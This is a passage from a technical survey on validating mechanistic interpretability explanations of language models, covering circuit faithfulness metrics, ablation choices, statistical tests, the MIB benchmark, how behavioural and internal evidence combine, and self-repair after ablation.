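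Here $b$ is the base input, $c$ the second input, $H$ the hypothesised algorithm with its variable $X$, and $N$ the network with its features $\Pi$. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

Mueller and colleagues looked for the features with several methods, including distributed alignment search, which trains directions in the activations to maximise this accuracy. For the carry, its best layer reached 65% in Llama-3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma-2 2B. For the answer variable in multiple-choice science questions, it reached 99% and 94%. The low scores for addition could mean that the models do not carry the one in this way, or that the information is somewhere the researchers did not look. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* also notes that researchers who test the wrong correspondence may miss a structure that is there.

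Mueller and colleagues excluded inputs that the model answered incorrectly, so the high scores don't show how it fails. The scores also depend on the choice of pairs. In the multiple-choice task, some pairs differ both in the position of the right answer and in the letters that label the options, so swapping the position produces a different output from swapping the answer itself. With less careful pairs, one could confuse the two variables.

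### Checking the intermediate steps

Causal scrubbing and interchange intervention accuracy evaluate a hypothesis by the model's final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, argue that an explanation should also match the model at each step. They divide the network $t$ and the explanation $h$ into the same number of steps. A function $\alpha_i$ translates the activations after step $i$ into values a person can read, such as a list of clauses, and $\gamma_i$ translates such values back into activations. They propose four axioms that must each hold with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ for an input $x$ from the chosen distribution.

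| Axiom | Condition at every step $i$ | What the researcher compares |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))$ | Intermediate values, with the explanation run from the start |
| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{<i}(x)))$ | Intermediate values, with one step of the explanation run on the network's own state |
| Prefix replaceability | $t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))))$ | Final outputs, after the explanation replaces the network up to step $i$ |
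| Component replaceability | $t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{<i}(x)))))$ | Final outputs, after the explanation replaces step $i$ only |

The subscript $\le i$ means all steps up to and including $i$, and $> i$ means all later steps. The prefix axioms are necessary because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong 5% of the time, the whole sequence could be wrong up to 50% of the time. To estimate $\epsilon$, the researcher counts violations on a set of test inputs and reports the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

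The case study in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* shows why intermediate values matter. It uses a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a formula true. One such formula is "($x_0$ or $x_1$) and ($x_1$ or not $x_2$)". On formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, the model was right 99.76% of the time.

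The team concluded that the first layer parses the formula into clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons test assignments, and the model outputs "satisfiable" if any of them is strongly active. The researchers described these neurons in two ways. In the simple version, a neuron becomes active if the formula is true under any assignment on that neuron's list. The other version uses decision trees, in which an assignment can also make a neuron less active.

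| Error rate at the 34 neurons | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation gives the wrong intermediate state | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| The final answer changes when the explanation replaces the network up to this point | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple version described the neurons much less accurately but preserved the model's answers better. One likely reason is that a single active neuron is enough for the model to answer "satisfiable", so a mistake about another neuron often doesn't change the answer. An interpreter who compared only the outputs would have preferred the less accurate description.

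The low error rates in the last row also depend on how the team translated the explanation back into activations. They gave each active neuron a value of 2, although they counted a neuron as active from 0.5. Without this increase, the answer changed for about 13.5% of formulas with the simple lists and 24.9% with the decision trees. The model's answers evidently depend on how active a neuron is, which neither version of the explanation describes. For the first layer, the explanation recovered the clauses in every test formula, but replacing the layer with it still changed up to 4.2% of answers.

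Palumbo and colleagues consider the four axioms necessary but possibly not sufficient. The axioms also require an interpreter to write down the whole algorithm step by step, which is feasible for a small model trained on a logic puzzle but much harder for a general language model.

### Statistical tests for circuits

A score of 87% does not show whether a circuit is good enough or how easily another circuit could match it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns such questions into statistical tests, three of which are strict.

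The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the null hypothesis is

$$\left| P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| < \epsilon$$

with $\epsilon = 0.1$ in their experiments. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the scores of what remains are statistically independent of the full model's scores, as they should be if the circuit did all the work. For minimality, the researchers add random connections to the circuit, assume that these are irrelevant, and measure how much the score changes when they take one out again. A connection in the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it changes the score no more than that.

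They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from artificial transformers with a known program built into the weights, and both passed all three tests. An induction circuit in a small model passed the tests of independence and minimality, and a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions passed only minimality. The indirect object circuit failed all three tests, as did another circuit in GPT-2 small that completes a range of years with a later year.

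However, the equivalence test is a questionable standard for accepting a circuit. A circuit that scored slightly below the model on every input would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test also means only that the test did not detect a difference, which is more likely with less data. Shi and colleagues did not study how often these tests miss a real difference.

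The minimality result is more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect object circuit, and about half of those in the year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. This is compatible with the finding that every head mattered at least slightly, which came from Wang and colleagues, who tested heads rather than connections and could remove other heads first to bring out an effect.

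Two other, more flexible tests compare the circuit with randomly chosen ones. To pass the sufficiency test, the circuit must be more faithful than a random circuit at least 90% of the time. The indirect object circuit passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. The partial necessity test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one of the same size, and the indirect object circuit passed this too. But under one type of ablation, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. Shi and colleagues concluded that damage after removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

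### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The 87% score for the indirect object circuit depends on several choices that Wang and colleagues could reasonably have made differently. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit with other choices and obtained scores from below 0% to above 100%. A score below 0% means that the circuit favours the wrong name, and a score above 100% means that it favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

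The score rose when they replaced values along individual connections instead of a head's whole output. It fell when they used values from another prompt instead of an average, or when they ablated the other heads at every position in the text. The version they consider closest to the original hypothesis, which replaces connections at the specified positions, gave a median score well above 100%.

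A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing the circuit's result by the model's. Suppose the model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, while the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method for their circuit, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gives that circuit substantially higher scores.

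The circuit also fails to match the model on many individual prompts, even though it matches on average. It did better when the right name came second in the sentence. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent.

Some of these choices change what the test measures. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer whose program they know, which calculates the proportion of x's so far in a text. One connection carries only the position of each token. Replacing its value with the value from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both, but setting it to zero breaks the program. The connection belongs in the circuit only if working out the position counts as part of the task. An earlier study reported that automatic methods failed to recover this circuit fully,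 but it used one type of ablation to search and another to define the right answer. When Miller and colleagues used the same type for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

Zero ablation tests whether the indirect object circuit also includes the components that make GPT-2 small produce a name at all. Mean ablation leaves that task to the rest of the model, so it tests only how the circuit chooses between names.

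### What the MIB benchmark standardised

MIB responded by fixing the inputs, the replacement values and the measures, so that researchers could at least compare methods. It covers four tasks, keeps some of the test data private, and gives each input a set partner from which the replacement values come. Mueller and colleagues define a circuit's faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

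where $m$ is the logit difference between the right answers to the two inputs and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means that it matches the full model.

They also separate two goals that earlier researchers had often mixed. Someone looking for the parts that help with a task wants $f$ to be high, even above 1. Someone looking for the model's actual algorithm wants $f$ to be close to 1, which requires including parts that work against the right answer. MIB has a measure for each, taken over circuits of many sizes:

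$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit a method finds when allowed to keep a proportion $k$ of the model's connections. A higher CPR is better, while the best CMD is 0. Including negative name movers lowers the CPR but may improve the CMD. Averaging over sizes also gives better scores to methods that find small faithful circuits, although the resulting score evaluates the method rather than any particular circuit.

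On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75. Circuits found by edge attribution patching, a fast search method, had a CMD of 0.03 when the search took its replacement values from the partner inputs and 0.29 when it used averages. MIB evaluates every circuit with values from the partner inputs, which favours a search that uses the same values, so this gap does not show that averages are worse in general. Scores on the benchmark are comparable because every circuit is tested on the same question, and someone who cares about a different question may need a different benchmark.

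Surprisingly, a slower method that measures the exact effect of each connection did not always do better than the fast one. Its CMD was 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where the fast method scored 0.15. This may be partly because the researchers had fewer examples for the slow method. The slow method also tests one connection at a time, which can mislead. In the model with two redundant paths, removing either path alone has no effect, so both look useless.

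*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition based on MIB improved on these results. The best approaches to finding circuits combined several methods or filtered out components with unstable effects. For locating variables, entrants did better with non-linear translations of the activations. These are more flexible, so they may also fit a wrong hypothesis more easily, much as a powerful probe can learn a task on its own.

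A circuit found on a standard benchmark may not be valid for other inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits for the indirect object task on variants of the prompts. One circuit, found on sentences with two people, had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people.

### What an interpreter can claim after a pass

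The faithfulness result for the indirect object circuit supports the claim that, on prompts from the 15 templates, the 26 heads keep 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference when all other heads take their average values from prompts with three names. A score above 100% from replacing individual connections does not refute this claim, because that experiment tests a different one. But Wang and colleagues would need to show that other reasonable interventions give similar results before shortening the claim to "these heads explain how GPT-2 small does the task".

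An interpreter who claims completeness also needs to report how they searched for gaps. As the greedy search showed, small gaps on random sets are weaker evidence than small gaps after a determined search for large ones. Even after such a search, only a mathematical proof could cover the inputs and interventions that the interpreter did not try. A pass also doesn't rule out a different circuit with an equally good, or even perfect, score.

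These choices give an interpreter many ways to find a test that a favoured circuit will pass. A stopping rule set in advance therefore specifies the components, replacement values, inputs and scoring method. It also sets limits for both individual prompts and the average, since the indirect object circuit could look faithful overall while failing on many of the sentences it was supposed to explain.

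## When behavioural and internal evidence count as agreeing

A behavioural test and an internal test can both succeed without supporting the same explanation. Suppose a language model answers French questions in French, and a probe finds a direction in its middle layers that separates French text from English. These results are compatible, but the model may not use that direction to choose the language of its answer.

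Behavioural and internal results agree only when one explanation predicts both. The interpreter might propose that the direction records the language of the user's instruction, and that later layers use it to choose the language of the answer. The model should then answer in English when an English instruction quotes a French paragraph. If the interpreter copies the value along this direction from a run on a French question into a run on an English one, the model should give its usual answer to the English question, but in French. If either prediction fails, the two kinds of evidence do not agree on this explanation.

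In general, behavioural and internal evidence agree on an explanation $E$ of a model $M$ if

$$M(x) \approx E(x) \quad \text{and} \quad M_i(x) \approx E_i(x)$$

for new inputs $x$ and new interventions $i$ within the explanation's scope. $M(x)$ is the model's output and $E(x)$ is the output that the explanation predicts. $M_i(x)$ and $E_i(x)$ are the same two outputs after the intervention. "New" means that the input or intervention played no part in forming the explanation, and the interpreter decides beforehand how close the match must be. The same $E$ appears in both conditions, so the interpreter may not use one account for the outputs and another for the interventions.

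Some explanations are too vague to meet this definition. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, which requires a mechanistic explanation to make testable predictions, refer to real entities inside the model and trace a step-by-step causal chain to the behaviour. "The model has learned French" identifies no internal entity or causal chain, so we can't use it to predict what an intervention will do.

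Behavioural and internal evidence are both necessary because two different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes two systems that an observer cannot distinguish by their behaviour at the moment of response, but can distinguish by one internal recording. Every such equivalence in the paper holds only for a particular delay or recording, and a different recording or intervention distinguishes the systems. Agreement between behavioural and internal evidence also depends on which tests were run, and a further test may show that they disagree.

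### How behaviour guides the search for a mechanism

Behaviour can also help an interpreter find an explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) object to the common contrast between studying a model's inner workings and studying its behaviour. They draw on philosophical work on how scientists discover mechanisms. The search usually starts with a phenomenon to explain, and behavioural data then limit which mechanisms are plausible. They think interpreters could map unexpected behaviour in edge cases, study how a skill breaks down and look for behavioural signatures of particular algorithms.

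Mistakes in addition could be one such signature. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may learn to add pairs of digits without carrying, since this gives the right digit whenever the previous column carries nothing. Such a model would get 23 + 45 right but answer 62 to 27 + 45. An interpreter who noticed this pattern would look for components that add digit pairs, but would not expect to find one that passes a carry between columns.

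To test this explanation, the interpreter should predict the network's answers to new sums, including wrong answers such as 51 for 38 + 23. To test it internally, the interpreter could replace the activations that supposedly hold the sum of the last digits with those from another problem. If the explanation is right, the last digit of the answer should change while the first stays the same.

### A ladder of claims

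The evidence an explanation needs depends on how much it claims. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues compare the study of neural networks with neuroscience and separate several inferences that researchers in both fields tend to treat as one. They intend their principles as questions to revisit during an investigation, in no fixed order, but we can also rank them by how much each claim asserts. The table applies this ranking to the indirect object task in GPT-2 small.

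| Claim | Supporting behavioural result | Supporting internal result |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | On some prompts, the output varies with which name is repeated | A probe reads the repeated name from the activations on new sentences |
| The model uses the information | Changing only which name is repeated changes the answer | Replacing the internal signal with its value from another prompt changes the answer to match |
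| The component has a stated role, such as copying names that other heads have not suppressed | In sentences with two unrepeated names, the model favours both over the repeated one | Redirecting a name mover's attention to another name raises that name's score |
| The roles are organised in a stated way | When no name is repeated, the model has no preference among the names | Blocking the heads that detect repetition affects the name movers only through the S-inhibition heads |
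| The organisation holds across conditions | The same successes and errors appear with new sentence structures or in a retrained model | The same roles pass the same tests there, even if different heads fill them |

A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Neuroscientists face the same problem. Hu and colleagues describe research on human vision in which experimenters could decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object.

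An intervention can change the output as predicted, but for a reason the explanation does not include. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) cites a finding by Makelov and colleagues that patching a chosen set of directions in the activations can change the output through a dormant pathway instead of the directions the interpreter meant to test.

To establish a component's role, the interpreter needs interventions that would give different results under rival accounts of that role. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, whose singing is disrupted at once when one brain region is temporarily silenced. This suggests that the region is essential, but birds with permanent damage to it sing poorly for a while and then recover. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits downstream, so its effect was a poor guide to what the region itself does. Ablation in a language model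 can mislead for similar reasons. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest predicting where an effect should appear, which quantities should change and which should stay the same.

A study of mice shows how to test organisation. During the delay before a planned movement, neurons in both halves of a mouse's brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each half might maintain this activity alone, the two might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but recovered quickly. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. So either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one half would not have shown this, just as removing components one at a time cannot reveal two redundant paths in a network.

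At the top of the ladder, the interpreter may have to make the explanation less specific about which components or features are involved. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly constant during training and across model sizes while the components that carry it out change. Similarly, sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model may find different features that occupy the same region of the activations. A claim that head 9 copies names might therefore fail in a retrained model where a claim that some head copies names would hold.

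For every claim on the ladder, researchers should also treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron, head or circuit, as a hypothesis. Williams and colleagues even doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. They would judge a division by how well it supports prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Every result also depends on how the researcher measured it. Lan and colleagues mention two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a network. A third study concluded that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

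### How much a second pass adds

A second successful test should raise confidence in an explanation, but it adds little if both tests could go wrong for the same reason. We can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose that an interpreter gives an explanation a probability of 0.2 before testing, which means odds of 1 to 4. Each of two tests favours the explanation 6 to 1, so a true explanation is six times as likely to pass as a false one. By Bayes' rule, after two passes,

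$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times L_1 \times L_2$$

$L_1$ is 6. $L_2$ is the probability that a true explanation passes the second test given that it passed the first, divided by the same probability for a false explanation. If the tests are independent, $L_2$ is also 6, and the odds become 0.25 × 6 × 6 = 9, or a probability of 0.9. If the second test always gives the same result as the first, $L_2$ is 1 and the probability is 0.6.

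Most real pairs of tests are only partly independent. Suppose a true explanation passes each test 90% of the time, regardless of its result on the other. A false explanation passes each test 15% of the time overall, but if it has passed the first, it passes the second 45% of the time because the tests share a flaw.

| Relation between the tests | $L_2$ | Odds after two passes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
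| Independent | 6 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| Partly dependent | 2 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| Fully dependent | 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.60 |

Behavioural and internal evidence commonly depend on each other because both come from the same prompts. For example, if the unrepeated name always comes first, neither the behavioural test nor patching can show whether the model picks the unrepeated name or just the first one. A head that carries only the first name will still produce the expected name when the interpreter patches in its value from another such prompt.

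Tests can also share a metric. Lan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary audit of a medical model that labels patients' descriptions as urgent or not. Researchers have used activation patching to find the components that recognise signs of a heart attack. The auditors check the prompts and the altered versions, retrace the search and reproduce the main results with new random seeds. They find no problems at first, but then notice that the study measured only the probability of the word "urgent". When they measure the gap between the scores of "urgent" and "non urgent", several of the supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect.

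A patch can make "urgent" more likely without favouring it over "non urgent", if both gain equally. Reproducing the result with new seeds could not reveal this, because the new runs used the same metric. Behavioural and internal tests also often share a metric, since researchers usually judge an intervention by its effect on the output. An internal test is more independent of the behavioural test if it compares intermediate values with those the explanation predicts.

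Shared assumptions about what counts as part of the circuit can be just as damaging. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) evaluates a core set of connections that an automatic search selected in Pythia language models. Keeping only those connections gave accuracies from 0.12 to 0.62 across the models. The more common and more lenient method, which keeps every outgoing connection from any component with at least one selected connection, gave accuracies from 0.51 to 0.99. The gap between the methods was 0.22 for Pythia-70m, the smallest model named, and 0.85 for Pythia-1.4b. An interpreter who used the lenient method on several kinds of prompt might conclude that the circuit holds across conditions, even though each high score depended on connections outside it.

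Finally, passing a test is weaker evidence when the interpreter has tried many explanations on the same data. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* warns that ordinary estimates from a fixed sample can mislead researchers who scan many candidates and refine them as results come in. If each false explanation had a 5% chance of passing and an interpreter tried 20 of them independently, at least one would pass about 64% of the time. The paper proposes "anytime-valid" estimates, whose margins of error remain correct even if the researcher keeps checking the results and decides when to stop based on them. These estimates would not correct a poor metric or biased prompts.

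An interpreter can rarely calculate how dependent two tests are on each other. But they can list the prompts, metrics, assumptions and earlier attempts the tests share, which shows where a further test would add the most evidence. For the medical model, recalculating once with a different metric was more useful than running any number of new seeds would have been.

### Requiring every test to pass

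A joint criterion can require every test to pass, average the scores, or grade the claim by how far the evidence goes. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* takes the first approach with its four axioms. This approach suits the definition of agreement because a strong result on the behavioural tests cannot make up for a failure on the internal ones, or vice versa.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, apply this rule to the internal part of an evaluation that also reports accuracy. They want evaluators to write down what any correct solution to a task must do and check whether the model does it. Their example is translating English requests into SQL, a language for querying databases. The model receives a request and a schema, a description of the database that includes its column names. A user might ask for a "url" when the column is called "website", so the model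 should use the schema to find the right name.

The researchers trained two copies of a small language model, TinyStories-33M, on the same requests and correct queries. One copy saw the schemas in training and the other did not. They then took 100 pairs of prompts that differed only in one word of the schema, with 20 pairs for each of five kinds of substitution. Some substitutions used a related word, such as "cost" for "price", and others an unrelated one. For each prompt, they measured the logit difference $d$ between the original word and its substitute, and calculated

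$$\Delta = d(\text{original schema}) - d(\text{altered schema})$$

A model passed on a pair only if it satisfied three rules:

1. Changing the word in the schema changes the model's preference, so that $|\Delta|$ is greater than 0.4.
2. Patching the original word's activations into the run with the altered schema, at one layer, restores at least 90% of the change.
3. The layer that most often works across the pairs also works for this one.

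The table shows the results alongside the models' accuracy on a separate test set. "Names" is the percentage of table and column names the model got right, and "exact" is the percentage of queries it got entirely right.

| Training | Schema shown in test | Schema hidden in test | Pairs that passed all three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| With schemas | Names 99.1%, exact 94.0% | Names 40.4%, exact 0.0% | 76% |
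| Without schemas | Names 83.6%, exact 10.4% | Names 93.5%, exact 72.1% | 59% |

The model trained without schemas got 93.5% of names right even with the schema hidden, so it must have relied on patterns in the requests. Habibi and colleagues stress that the two models differ by only about 5 points on names when each is tested as it was trained, but by 17 points on the rules. They conclude that the internal rules show a difference between the models that accuracy does not.

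Their results support a weaker conclusion. Accuracy on names does not show the difference between the models, but the percentage of exact queries differs by 22 points. The gap is much larger when both models see the schema (94.0% against 10.4%) and when neither does (0.0% against 72.1%). A well-chosen behavioural test would therefore have distinguished the models more clearly than the internal rules did.

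The rules were also too easy to pass. A model that never saw a schema in training passed on 59% of the pairs. If these two models are typical, a model that checks the schema is only about 1.3 times as likely to pass on a given pair as one that doesn't (76% against 59%). With a prior of 0.2, one pass raises the probability that a model checks the schema to only about 0.24. The rules worked better for pairs of related words that had both been column names in training, where the pass rates were 55% and 25%, but each of those rates comes from 20 pairs.

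One likely reason is that the rules are not independent. Since the two prompts differ in only one word, restoring the activations at that word in an early layer restores nearly everything that distinguishes them. A model that satisfies the sensitivity rule will then often satisfy the patching rule too, whatever it does with the schema. The first three layers accounted for 89% of the pairs that the schema-trained model passed. The sensitivity rule also ignores the sign of $\Delta$, so a model can pass even if the change moves its preference in the wrong direction.

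Habibi and colleagues tried other thresholds, and the schema-trained model stayed 10 to 20 points ahead. They acknowledge that researchers should calibrate the thresholds on tasks with known mechanisms and that patching may work through unintended pathways. They also limit the proposal to tasks with a clearly correct algorithm, which excludes open-ended writing. The size of the underlying effect is somewhat uncertain because the paper gives the average difference in $\Delta$ between the models as 1.23 in the main discussion but 0.93 in its breakdown by type of substitution.

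Requiring every test to pass can also reject true explanations. If a true explanation passes each of five independent tests 90% of the time, it passes all five only 59% of the time. The problem is worse when the pass mark is close to the true score. According to *Same behavior, different mechanism*, the amount of data needed to certify a claim about a circuit grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two. A circuit with a true score of 87% would then need about 25 times as much data to clear a pass mark of 85% as one with a true score of 95%. It is also harder to show that no smaller circuit suffices than to show that some circuit of a given size does, because the first requires ruling out every smaller circuit and the second requires only one example.

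### Averaging scores and grading claims

Averaging scores avoids rejecting an explanation over one narrow failure. It is useful for comparing methods over many tasks, where nobody has to accept any particular explanation. Barez and colleagues propose evaluating methods on five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. A single explanation that scored 1 on four of these and 0 on causal validity would average 0.8, even though interventions had provided no evidence that the named components produce the behaviour.

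The earlier invented numbers also show why averaging test results is a poor way to decide whether to accept an explanation. A true explanation fails a test 10% of the time and a false one 85% of the time, so a failure is stronger evidence against the explanation than a pass is for it. After one pass and one independent failure, the probability that the explanation is true falls from the prior of 0.2 to about 0.15, whereas an average would treat the same record as halfway to success. The interpreter's next step after such a failure depends on which part of the explanation or the test was at fault.

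A graded verdict keeps more of this information. Lan and colleagues propose a system that would record the evidence and assumptions behind each claim and estimate how certain the claim is. If researchers later showed that an assumption was false, the system would lower the rating of every claim that depends on it and alert the people who follow those claims. They suggest calculating the ratings with a form of probabilistic logic and leaving the final judgement to people. The system is still a proposal, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

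*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) grades how well a claim matches its evidence. It places both the method and the claim on a ladder of causal evidence and records a gap when the claim is on a higher rung than the method. Common gaps include claiming causation from probing alone, calling a circuit "the" circuit without testing alternatives, and claiming generality from one distribution of inputs. A paper with a modest claim that fits its evidence therefore rates better than one that claims more from the same evidence.

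But graders do not always agree. Several language models were among the annotators of 186 claims, and the share they judged too strong ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 50.5% for GPT-5.2. The annotators' agreement about the size of the gap was between 0.52 and 0.64, depending on the type of paper, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A graded verdict is therefore more useful when it lists the evidence for the grade, so that a reader who would have graded differently can see why.

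The interpreter can combine the two approaches by requiring both the behavioural and the internal prediction to hold at each rung of the ladder, and reporting the highest rung the explanation reaches without a failure below it. This prevents good results about one component's role from hiding poor results about how the components work together.

By this rule, the behavioural and internal evidence agree on only some claims about the indirect object circuit. GPT-2 small reliably prefers the unrepeated name, and interventions by Wang and colleagues changed that preference, so both kinds of evidence support the claim that the model uses information about repetition. The internal evidence also supports the stronger claim about the name movers' role, because their weights show that they copy names. But most of the behavioural evidence comes from the templates the team used to find the circuit,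 so sentences with new structures would be a stronger test of that role. The claim about organisation does not meet the rule, because the greedy search found large gaps between the circuit and the model that the team could not explain.

This grade would be enough for someone who wants to know whether GPT-2 small tracks repeated names at all, but anyone hoping to remove the behaviour by editing the model would first have to explain the gaps.

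## What to revise when the two kinds of evidence disagree

Suppose GPT-2 small gives the right name on a new type of sentence, but ablating its name mover heads barely changes the answer on those sentences. The prediction that the answer would change depended on the proposed role of the heads, the description of the behaviour, the choice of sentences, and the assumption that ablation removes a head's contribution and does nothing else. Any of these could be wrong, so a researcher who immediately revises the proposed circuit may correct the wrong thing.

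### Finding the source of a disagreement

The table lists five common sources of disagreement, with a test that helps to isolate each one.

| Possible source | Test | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| The description of the target behaviour is wrong | Vary the inputs and leave the model's internals alone | The intact model departs from the description |
| The inputs are unrepresentative | Repeat both tests unchanged on a fresh sample from the whole scope, and score each kind of input separately | The disagreement disappears, or occurs only on one kind of input |
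| The component has another role | Choose an intervention for which the two roles predict different results | The results fit the other role |
| The intervention produces an artefact | Repeat the intervention with other replacement values, or along fewer connections | The disagreement depends on the type of intervention |
| Several mechanisms produce the behaviour | Remove the suspected mechanisms separately, then together | Removing both does much more damage than the separate removals suggest, or each matters on different inputs |

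It makes sense to check the behaviour and the inputs first, because those tests are easy to run and every intervention is judged against the intact model's behaviour. The next check should be for artefacts of the intervention, since a faulty intervention can also mislead the interpreter about a component's role.

Some cases fit two rows. If other heads take over after the name movers are ablated, the interpreter needs to know whether those heads also contribute in the intact model. If they do, the intact model has several mechanisms. If they start only after the ablation, the account of the intact model may be right, but it does not cover the ablated model.

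### Self-repair after an ablation

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from models running on ordinary text and measured how much the rest of the model compensated. Earlier studies had observed this self-repair on narrow tasks or after removing whole layers.

They started from a head's direct effect, which is the amount that its output itself adds to the logit of the correct next token. This leaves out any influence through later components. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

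$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. For example, suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit and its replacement adds nothing. Without compensation, the logit would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many attention heads in Pythia-1B showed self-repair on a million tokens of the model's training data, including some in the last layer. Heads in later layers of other models did too. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied so much that no single correction factor would work. For the same head, it could be almost zero on one token and so large on another that the model did better without the head. For one head in Pythia-410M, the direct effect had no clear relation to the effect of ablating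 it.

Part of this compensation is a side effect of arithmetic. Before a model turns the residual stream into logits, a step called LayerNorm divides it by a number that grows with its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides by less and every remaining contribution grows. For a head with no other components after it,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

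where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation. With an original logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a $\Delta\text{DE}$ of −0.5, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21, so a 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They had to limit individual percentages to between 0 and 100 to get a usable average, and they treat the result as rough. The type of ablation also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect, the ratio was above 1 for 91% of tokens when they ablated with values from other text and 100% when they ablated with zeros.

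Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of a head's contribution. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, their net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Different neurons do this on different prompts. For one head, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

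Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves, but the LayerNorm result made them doubt this. They also discuss the idea that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. When they gave the backup name movers the input that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to copy names, which fits this idea, but previous token heads and induction heads did not seem to have such backups.

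The interpreter can test whether self-repair explains a disagreement by repeating the ablation while holding groups of later components, including LayerNorm, at their original values. If the missing drop appears when one group is held fixed, that group was compensating. Rushing and Nanda also recommend avoiding zero ablation. They think self-repair is often tolerable when the aim is only to find the most important heads, because those stand out, but it can cause borderline heads to be misclassified. Their measurements cover only models up to early 2024, such as GPT-2 and Llama-7B.

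Self-repair makes a component look less important than it was. The zebra finches in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* illustrate the opposite error, since suddenly silencing a brain region made it look more important than permanently damaging it did. An ordinary ablation resembles sudden silencing because the weights have no time to adapt. The closest equivalent of permanent damage would be to keep training the model without the component. If the behaviour came back, the model would have learned to manage without the component, but it could still have relied on it before.

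### Patches that activate an unused pathway

An intervention can also make a component look important even if the model does not normally use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when a researcher patches a single direction in the activations instead of a whole component.

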